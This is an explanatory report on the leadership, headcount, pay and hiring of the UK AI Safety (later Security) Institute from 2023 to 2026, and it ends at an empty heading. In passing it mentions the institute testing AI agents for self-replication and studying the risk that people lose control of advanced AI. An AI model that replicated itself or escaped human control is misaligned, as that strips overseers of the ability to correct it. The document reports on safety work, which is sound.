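# Leadership and staffing of the UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

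## The institute and the people appointed to lead it

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons, and report their findings to ministers. It began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce (the Taskforce), which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned into AISI in November. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Until the summer of 2026 it belonged to a single ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is not a regulator, and the labs that build frontier AI, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, let it test their models by voluntary agreement.

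### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines. In a press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised the new body "the same agility and delegated authority". As well as safety, its brief at this stage included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

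DSIT narrowed that brief in November 2023, when Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Under the plan in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce's research team became the core of AISI, while the work on public services and national capability stayed with the ministry's policy officials. AISI would test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not certify models as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release them. DSIT described the institute as permanent and promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money.

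Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the choice in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of DSIT. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

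Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, presented these changes as a better label for priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is only partly right, because Kyle removed two subjects from the institute's work. DSIT's November 2023 plan had made societal impacts one of four areas for early testing, with biased outputs and systemic discrimination as examples, and Kyle took out both. Another of the four areas, the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, remained after the change of name. Both the letter and the statement warned that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

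### A start-up under ordinary rules

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report that September, describing how fast it meant to hire and work. The phrase had no legal meaning. According to a background note at the end of the report, the Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the use of public money. DSIT's ministers were also accountable to Parliament. The Taskforce's spending went through DSIT's annual accounts and the usual Treasury controls, and its appointees came under DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government.

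Unusually, the chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State at DSIT, whereas the head of a unit inside a ministry would normally report only within it. The post was a direct ministerial appointment, which DSIT (2024) defines as an appointment by ministers to a non-statutory office, usually for a short-term, advisory role. Such an arrangement is quick to set up because it needs no Act of Parliament, but it leaves the whole structure under the control of whichever ministers are in office.

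The Taskforce was not legally independent, but its first advisory board gave it access to senior government and security officials. The members included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. The board carried over to AISI. The security agencies were therefore represented near the top of the organisation well before Kyle added "security" to its name.

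### How the senior posts divided the work

The chair was a part-time outsider who helped to recruit researchers, wrote the public progress reports and had direct access to Downing Street. The director, a full-time official, ran the organisation and its civil service team. Research directors led the scientific work, some of them while keeping university posts. The chief scientist advised most of the research teams and brought technical questions into policy discussions. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also among the most senior technical figures, but the government's announcements about her give her title and not her duties.

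In the November 2023 plan, DSIT also said that it would shortly begin the process of appointing a chief executive. The title does not appear in the institute's later lists of its leaders, and a director has continued to lead the institute.

### Ian Hogarth and the terms of the chairmanship

Ian Hogarth was a technology investor before becoming chair. He had founded the concert start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, and was a visiting professor at University College London. He had also invested early in Anthropic, as The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This investment was awkward because the institute would test Anthropic's models.

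In September 2023 the House of Lords communications committee asked how the ministry was handling Hogarth's holdings. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, replied that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and signed a joint statement of the measures (Munby, 2023). She declined to publish the statement, saying it was commercially sensitive. The main terms were not published in an official register until October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth's appointment.

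DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, shows that four of Hogarth's investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. He sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and a stake in the AI company Faculty, which the ministry had not judged to be in scope. The price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if they had since risen. This was meant to stop him from profiting from anything that happened after he took office, including the Taskforce's own actions.

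Hogarth "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from his shares in Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. This suggests that he did not sell these shares. DSIT does not describe the arrangements, and it gives no buyers, sums or dates for the sales of his other stakes.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information from the role to outside interests. Because he remained a general partner at Plural throughout, he agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The recusal extended to direct economic interests in such companies, except where he counted as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. These terms were fairly strict for a part-time post. Their weakness was the secrecy of the first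 sixteen months, when Parliament had only Munby's assurance to rely on.

DSIT gives the start of the chairmanship as 12 June 2023 in its table of appointments and as 14 June in its account of the conflict agreement. The appointment was announced publicly on 18 June. The first term ran to 11 December 2024, a two-month second term ran to 9 February 2025, and a third ran from 10 February to 9 December 2025. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer of 18 December 2025 to a parliamentary question, put the time commitment at ten days a year and listed the appointment among those that had ended.

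Yet in November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still named Hogarth as chair. The list had been updated since 2025, because it includes a director who took over in August 2026. It may still be wrong, since at least one detail elsewhere on the page is out of date. Most likely, Hogarth stayed on, or came back, under a new appointment that the government did not announce. No public notice of a renewal has been found, and Murray's answer is the last dated official statement on the matter.

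### Oliver Ilott, the founding director

Oliver (Ollie) Ilott had arrived by September 2023 from Downing Street, where he had been deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister and had run the domestic side of the private office. He had earlier been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, before working on Brexit and leading the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team. Hogarth, who joked in the first progress report that he was still learning to speak "civil service", described Ilott as known across government for building teams. Hogarth was an investor who knew the AI world, and he was deliberately paired with an official who knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

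Ilott was the director, never the interim director. Hogarth introduced him in September 2023 as "the Director for the Taskforce", and DSIT's official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, calls him a founding director of the institute. The November 2023 plan does not mention him, so it does not describe his post as temporary, though DSIT's search for a chief executive might suggest that it was. Ilott's interim post was a later one, as DSIT's interim director general for AI, which he took in August 2025.

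### The researchers

Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. She left the company in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to Markson (2025) in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Hogarth (2024) singled her out in the institute's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, as a pioneer of safety protocols whose work had already been very valuable.

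In September 2023 the Taskforce announced Yarin Gal as the first research director. Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there. Hogarth said in the same report that David Krueger would help scope the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend). In October Hogarth added a second research director, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for work on the ethics of algorithms.

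Neither Krueger nor Chowdhury stayed long. By 5 February 2024 Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after about six months, having signed up only for the early phase. Chowdhury had been a named research director for four months at most. Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could work on other projects, but he did not make clear whose idea her departure was. He put both departures in the context of a reorganisation since the summit, in which the institute had consolidated its team around a core plan of research and engineering.

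The same report announced two replacements. One was Geoffrey Irving, who had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, and before that a safety team at OpenAI and a group at Google Brain that worked on automated theorem proving. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed way of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue against each other and a human judges. Hogarth saw the hire as a vindication, because a potential recruit had told him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might find some good people but perhaps never anyone like Irving.

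Chris Summerfield, the other new research director, was professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. He was responsible for research on societal impacts, which covered what people use AI systems for and how interacting with them affects people. Although Kyle later removed bias from the institute's agenda, Summerfield was still a research director in November 2026, and the institute's research areas still included AI's influence on people's views.

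Irving writes in his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute but officially started in April 2024. The announcement came after he decided to join but before he started. One of his first tasks was to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety pledges that AI companies made at the next international summit in May. Soon afterwards, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

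At first Irving spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases and the rest on broad questions, from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20 per cent on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. His title changed from research director to chief scientist at some point between April 2024 and his departure in 2026. Irving does not say when, and the other official records of appointments do not mention the change. The shift in how he spent his time suggests that the new title recognised a role that had grown gradually.

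### The succession

Two of the institute's most senior people took on larger jobs in August 2025. Ilott was promoted to interim director general, overseeing AISI and AI opportunities. Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, succeeding Clifford, who had left at the end of July. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her appointment gave AISI more influence at the centre of government, though she had less time for her work at the institute.

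Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, succeeded Ilott. The institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it. Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Beaumont had started the month before, which surrounding events place in autumn 2025, and judged that the choice would strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. According to his official biography, the AI Security Institute's *Adam Beaumont*, he had also led an AI research lab, dealt with major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington.

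Beaumont's title was "Interim Director" in the biography but "Director" in Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, which the institute published that December. "Interim" is the safer description because the institute used it again when he left. Beaumont, not Ilott, therefore led AISI on a temporary basis, and he did so for most of a year.

Irving announced his own departure in May 2026. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit for alignment research there while continuing to advise AISI. He invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. By November, Pawan Mudigonda had joined Summerfield as a research director, and Gal's name was no longer on the list. Mudigonda was a former Google DeepMind scientist who had worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms.

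UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that in August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director. As Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, de Zoete had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also founded a technology company and served on the board of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been head of safety in the original Taskforce and then deputy director of AISI's research unit, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN described him as a new arrival. Leung, no longer the Prime Minister's adviser, became vice-chair. After three years, most of the institute's leaders were still people who had helped build it, and the main exceptions were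 in scientific roles.

On 22 July 2026 the government of Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, announced that it would close DSIT, AISI's parent ministry, and move its functions to other departments. The government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new central office that combines Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. This taskforce is separate from the Taskforce of 2023, although Leung is also a security adviser to the new one.

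In November 2026, official pages still differed on which department AISI belonged to. The institute's own website listed it under DSIT, while GOV.UK, the government's main site, described the AI Security Institute as "part of the Cabinet Office". The GOV.UK entry is the better guide because it matches the July announcements. The move also showed what the background note of September 2023 had implied, that the Prime Minister can decide where to put a unit that is legally just part of a ministry.

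## What the progress reports say about staff numbers

Hogarth wrote four public progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, which he compared to the updates that start-ups send their investors. They are the main source for the early growth of the research team and include many numbers, but they define few of the terms they use.

### From one researcher to more than thirty

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to join. In its first report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce put the combined experience of its researchers at more than 50 years. By 30 October it had raised the figure to 150 years and announced that the team's capacity had tripled. Neither report gave a headcount.

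Hogarth first published a headcount in the third report, in February 2024, when the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) listed more than 30 but no longer gave a figure for years of experience.

| Date | Researchers | Years of frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | not given | 150 |
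| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 (to January) |
| 20 May 2024 | over 30 | not given |

Hogarth called Rajkumar a "frontier AI researcher" in the first report, but in the fourth he gave Rajkumar's job as AI policy adviser to the technology secretary. A strict count of people whom DSIT employed to research frontier AI might therefore start at zero rather than one. This makes little difference to the later totals, but any claim that the number grew by a certain multiple since June 2023 depends on counting one person who had a different job.

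### Why Hogarth counted years

Hogarth introduced the measure in reply to people who doubted that governments could understand the technology. He quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said in May 2023 that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth wanted to build state capacity, here the government's ability to understand and test frontier AI with its own staff. If the government mainly lacked people who had worked on such systems, it made sense to count its recruits' years of experience with them. In a headcount, Irving, who had spent eight years in machine learning, would have counted the same as a graduate in a first job.

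The commitment to the measure grew firmer until February 2024. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote only that "if this is our metric for state capacity", it had risen by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. In October the Frontier AI Taskforce described this as a promise to hold itself accountable by tracking the total. The February report called the measure the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. The May report omitted it without explanation.

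Counting years of experience also made a small team sound large. Readers of the October report could not tell whether "150 years of frontier AI research experience" meant 15 people or 50. The total was probably still rising when Hogarth stopped publishing it, since thirty researchers with the average experience of the February team would have had about 220 years between them. A falling figure is therefore an unlikely reason for dropping it.

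### What the totals hide

The team's total experience rose from 3 years in June 2023 to just over 50 in September, then tripled to 150 in under eight weeks. From November to January it grew by 12 per cent, to 168 years. The team added about 13 years of experience a week in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, and less than one and a half a week afterwards.

The early growth was fast partly because the total started at three, so the first few senior recruits were bound to multiply it. The summit also gave the Taskforce a reason to bring people in quickly for short periods. Krueger was one such recruit, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, were due to come on secondment. Growth after the summit was slower, but it was net of any departures, so there may still have been a fair amount of hiring.

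If the 168 years of experience belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about 7.3 years. That would be an experienced group, but the average doesn't show how the experience was spread. The same total could come from 21 people with eight years each or 84 people with two years each. A government might reasonably prefer either team, depending on whether it needed people to design new tests or to run many of them.

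Hogarth also never defined frontier experience. He described Irving's eight years as "in machine learning", a much wider field. The reports do not show how many years he counted for Leung, whose field was governance, or for Summerfield, a neuroscientist, or whether he counted secondees and part-time academics such as Gal in full.

A parliamentary answer from autumn 2023 makes this uncertainty more serious. In it, DSIT said the Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer is undated, but the government used that name only from September to November. If the count dates from early September, when the total was just over 50 years, the researchers averaged about 3.6 years of experience each. The nine people who joined by January would then have needed about 13 years each to bring the total to 168, mostly from before large language models existed. If the 14 were the whole team at the end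 of October, they averaged nearly 11 years, and the nine who followed added only two years each.

The later date gives a more believable result, although an average of 11 years is still high for a team that included Rajkumar. Alternatively, DSIT may have counted only its own employees, while Hogarth included academics and secondees employed by other organisations. The totals of experience would then describe all the expertise the Taskforce could call on, although only staff on the payroll are a lasting addition to state capacity.

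Outside expertise was part of the plan. A week after the summit, Emran Mian, then a director general at DSIT, told MPs that the Taskforce had not tried to do everything in-house. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October, and the institute had more than 20 by February. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Mian also said that building the team was "very much work in progress", but that the quality of the recruits had pleasantly surprised him.

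Even a well-defined total for years of experience would not measure retention. Twenty people who stay for three months add five years to the total without anyone being hired, while the loss of one veteran can cancel out the arrival of several juniors. Hogarth reported that Krueger and Chowdhury had left, but he never gave a turnover rate.

The other is output, which the institute later measured by counting models. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's anniversary post of November 2024, says that AISI had evaluated 16 models. Beaumont put the total at more than 30 in December 2025. On those figures, the institute tested models at roughly the same rate in its second year as in its first, with a much larger technical team. But the work had changed. By 2025 the institute was also testing AI agents for signs of self-replication and had published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.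 A count of models is a poor measure of that kind of work, so the figures don't show that the extra staff achieved little.

### The target of 50 to 60

The February 2024 report contained a firmer commitment. Hogarth had taken on 23 technical researchers and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The target probably refers to technical researchers too, since the figure of 23 came in the same sentence.

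The team grew by at least seven people in the 15 weeks to 20 May, or about one a fortnight. At that pace it would have had about 45 researchers at the end of December, a little short of the target. Hogarth planned to hire faster. The institute was advertising for research engineers and scientists in London, and it had just announced an office in San Francisco.

Sunak called a general election two days later, which may have slowed AISI's recruitment. In October Clark, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) had paused recruitment because of the pre-election period and had not yet resumed it. i.AI is a separate government team that builds AI tools for public services, and it had joined DSIT in July. There is no sign that AISI also paused recruitment, but it was recruiting in the same civil service in the same months.

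Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in the anniversary post and did not mention the target, though they ended it with an invitation to apply for jobs. The permanent secretary's opening statement in DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025) does not give the institute's size either. It mentions more than 100 outside experts who had joined since April 2024, but they worked across the whole ministry, in teams "from AI Policy to International Research".

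The next public figure came in August 2025, when the AI Security Institute advertised for a research director to develop researchers across "our 100-person technical team" (*Research Director*, 2025). Growth from just over 30 to 100 in 15 months is a net gain of about one person a week, twice the rate of early 2024. If the institute grew steadily, it had about 64 technical staff at the end of 2024 and beat its target, but it missed the target if most of the hiring came in 2025.

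So the institute may have reached 50 to 60 on time, and it was certainly well past that number eight months after the deadline. For a new unit in a ministry, a delay of a few months would have been a minor failing. The institute's silence about the target is harder to excuse, because it had set the target itself and had reported its progress every few months until May 2024.

In September 2023, Hogarth had also planned to scale up the team "by another order of magnitude". If he was still measuring the team by its combined years of experience, his goal was about 500 years. A technical team of 100 would reach that with an average of only five years each, so the institute may have met this goal too, though long after it had stopped counting years of experience.

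### How many people work there in all

The reports counted researchers, who were a minority of the officials working on AI at DSIT. In December 2023 Munby told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that about 120 of DSIT's staff of a little over 2,000 worked in its dedicated AI teams. Ten weeks later, in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Bhatti (2024) gave a combined figure of roughly 200 for AISI and the AI Policy Directorate, which covered subjects such as regulation and international engagement.

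Neither Munby nor Bhatti counted the institute's staff separately from the policy teams. The 23 technical researchers in February 2024 made up about one in nine of Bhatti's 200 officials. AISI's full staff, including managers and policy people, numbered somewhere between 23 and 200.

The same confusion between technical staff and all staff appears in the later counts. In late 2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed "100+ technical staff" and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. DSIT (2026) also reported in its annual report that July that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". But in May 2026 The New York Times reported a total of "roughly 100 employees", in an article that The Star republished.

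These figures can both be right only if almost everyone at the institute is technical, which is unlikely given its own list of teams. The newspaper probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total. DSIT's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a statement by the permanent secretary, Mian, in a document laid before Parliament. The institute therefore probably has noticeably more than 100 staff, though the official figures do not show how many more.

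All of the figures for technical staff come from the institute or its parent ministry, and the category has changed. The figures covered "technical researchers" in 2024, a "technical team" by 2025 and "technical staff" by 2026. The later terms could include software engineers or research managers whom Hogarth had left out. But the new labels cannot explain most of the growth. Even if a third of the 100 people mentioned in the August 2025 advert would not have counted as researchers in May 2024, the number of researchers would still have roughly doubled between those dates.

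The figures are much weaker evidence of what has happened since. "Over 100" could mean 101 or 180, and the institute gave much the same figure from August 2025 to late 2026. Growth may have levelled off, or the institute may not have updated the figure. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that the team had grown that year, but did not say by how much.

A more exact count would not have been difficult. When an MP asked about i.AI in the summer of 2024, Clark (2024) replied in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* that it had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff out of an agreed 70. A similar answer for AISI, with the numbers joining and leaving each year, would be far more informative than another round total. Turnover matters especially at AISI because it recruits people for short stays. The August 2025 advert asked applicants to commit to only 12 months, even for a post leading one of the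 institute's research teams.

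## Pay, recruitment and why people joined

AISI's salaries were high for a British university or ministry, but the labs paid its senior recruits far more, and the institute's leaders have said so since 2023. Even so, a common explanation for AISI's success in hiring is that its pay was competitive with the labs'.

### How the salaries work

Most of AISI's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000, on a scale with five levels. At each level, AISI adds a technical talent allowance to an ordinary civil service base salary. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it as they like. AISI keeps its research posts outside the DDaT pay framework, the standard civil service pay scheme for digital, data and technology jobs, on the grounds that they need in-depth expertise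 in frontier AI.

The current figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advert for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents. The last column comes from an earlier institute advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, which listed the same totals.

| Level | Total pay | Base, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 | Base, earlier advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
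| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £35,720 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £42,495 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £55,805 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £68,770 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £68,770 |

The £145,000 salary at Level 7 consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base only, or about £21,600 a year. At the same rate, a contribution on the full salary would be about £42,000. Because Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 does not increase the pension.

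Total salaries have not kept up with prices. In June 2024 the top salary in DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) was £135,000, made up of £68,770 in base pay and £66,230 in allowance. Two years later the total was still £135,000. AISI had raised the base and cut the allowance by the same amount, so a new recruit at that level got about £1,700 more in pension contributions but no more salary.

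### Compared with universities, ministries and labs

AISI pays more than British academic research. In September 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, was advertising salaries of £45,505 to £51,465 for an AI researcher with a doctorate and £57,000 to £58,482 for a senior one. AISI's lowest salary was £6,500 above the top of the senior range. The Turing's defence and security jobs paid up to £82,500, which was closer to AISI's salaries.

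The gap with ordinary civil service pay is also large. In December 2024 DSIT paid its Grade 6 staff in AI policy, who rank just below the senior civil service, between £67,250 and £79,440. Technical staff on the DDaT framework may have earned more. But AISI's top two levels paid more than the £117,800 maximum for a deputy director in the government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024).

AISI's non-technical staff are on the ordinary scales. AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert from March 2026, offered £81,000 to £117,800 to run recruitment, finance, security and office operations. Some of the institute's engineers would therefore earn more than its head of operations. The advert also put the total number of staff at around 250, a figure the progress reports never gave. With just over 100 of them in technical jobs, more than half of the institute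 would have had no access to the higher scale.

Lab pay is harder to establish because the evidence is personal accounts, not salary scales. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been its hardest challenge. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI that month, according to Perrigo's profile in TIME. The Star reported that by May 2026 many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

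Packages of that size usually include shares that employees receive over several years. Even spread over four years, $2 million would be $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times AISI's £145,000 (about $195,000). These accounts mostly concern people the labs especially wanted, and the difference may have been much smaller for a junior engineer in London.

AISI was still working on pay and retention in mid-2026, when it advertised for a pay and reward lead at a salary of £44,620. The person would work on the technical allowance and on retention, which AISI described in the advert as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer.

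### Exceptions at the top

The most senior scientists can earn well over £145,000. The government's *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025* gives Irving's total pay as £230,000 to £234,999. He was graded as a deputy director and earned about twice the usual maximum for that rank. He also earned more than DSIT's permanent secretary (£174,000 to £179,999) and the government's chief scientific adviser (£210,000 to £214,999). The list describes him as chief technical scientist, so his title changed from research director before October 2025.

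Leung is not among DSIT's entries in the list of full-time officials who earn £174,000 or more, so she probably earned less than that, unless another body employed her.

In June 2026 AISI advertised for two people to lead the institute as equals, at very different salaries. AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for the research leader, with a pension contribution on the whole amount. AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* lists £100,000 to £162,500 for the leader responsible for policy, national security and operations. The government was paying extra for scarce research expertise, not for seniority or management responsibility.

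Irving's salary was very unusual for a ministry, but less so for the wider public sector. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that DSIT sponsors, paid its chief technology officer at least £260,000, but with a much smaller pension.

### Hiring without open competition

AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service normally does. In the AI industry, the process from application to starting work normally takes a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). By law, civil service jobs usually go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from this requirement when the needs of the service justify it.

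In 2024 AISI and the Commission began to test a new form of exemption called a class approval. The Commission sets conditions in advance on the type of job and how the ministry will assess candidates. The ministry can then make several appointments without naming the people first or asking permission for each one. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments regularly. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot, but its account of its own scheme is favourable and does not include how long AISI took to hire anyone.

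The exemption let AISI hire outsiders without a competition, but only for a fixed period, which helps to explain why so many of its jobs are short-term. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI appointed in this way at senior pay levels, in returns dated April to October 2025. They included the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers and the chief information security officer. All 15 were appointed for 24 months.

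The AI Safety Institute was already hiring on such terms in April 2024, when it advertised posts of 12 to 24 months and listed "Temporary (not fair and open)" among the contract types, along with loans and secondments. DSIT said in its *Response* to questions about appointments since the July 2024 election that many of its recent exemptions were for AISI technical staff with skills the civil service lacked.

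Secondments and part-time posts let people join without giving up their existing jobs. Gal and Summerfield, for example, kept their university posts. But none of the 15 senior appointments in 2025 was a secondment, and the cyber security advert specified at least four days a week for 24 months, which would be difficult to combine with a full university job.

As well as advertising jobs, AISI's talent team approached researchers at labs and start-ups who would not normally consider government work, and represented the institute at conferences. The San Francisco office announced in May 2024 would have put AISI close to the labs' staff. However, its 2026 adverts listed London and six other British cities as places to work, but not San Francisco.

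### Where staff came from, and what vetting restricted

By February 2025 the AI Security Institute was telling applicants that its staff included former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and machine learning professors from Oxford and Cambridge. Others came from non-profits, including Chowdhury, who had co-founded Humane Intelligence to test AI systems for social harms. The institute said its policy and operations teams included people from Downing Street and the national security agencies.

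AISI does not publish how many of its staff came from each employer, so "alumni" of a lab could mean a handful of people. Some technical staff had never worked at a lab. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Recruits like Davies could join because AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, which broadly require British, Irish or Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

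Security vetting is a harder obstacle for foreigners. Everyone must pass a basic check before starting, and the institute strongly prefers technical staff who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the higher-level security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten years.

A researcher who moved from California on a 24-month contract might qualify for security clearance only as the contract ended. Not every job needs clearance, but GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how newcomers without it cannot discuss their findings in classified settings. This matters because the institute advises the security agencies and recruits from a mostly American industry.

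### Why they joined

Leung told Perrigo that the pay cut was worth it because decisions about AI should be made outside the companies that develop it, by a body that represents the public. Irving gave two main reasons for joining in his 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also thought he could do more good at AISI than in a lab's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one agreed with him.

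Irving was also uncomfortable at the labs because safety work there makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the arguments for doing that safety work were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". At AISI he was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall.

Irving later changed his mind about part of this, as he explained in his 2026 farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside an AI company, and that he was putting it aside to advise on policy. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. He had come to think that safety teams at the labs worked within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could try others. He thought some of AISI's work was valuable because it happened inside government,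 and some simply because the institute was independent and full of talented people. The second benefit does not depend on being in government, and Irving was leaving to start a non-profit.

He also wrote that "government friction" at AISI had decreased in many ways, because officials tended to give more freedom to teams that used it to produce results. He did not describe the friction or say which parts of it remained.

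Irving ended both essays with a recruitment pitch and had little reason to dwell on the institute's faults, so the essays are weak evidence about those faults. They are better evidence about his motives, because he gave specific reasons and admitted that he had been wrong. His pay was not typical of the institute's staff. Neither essay discusses his salary, which was far above the limit for most of his colleagues.

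### Who left

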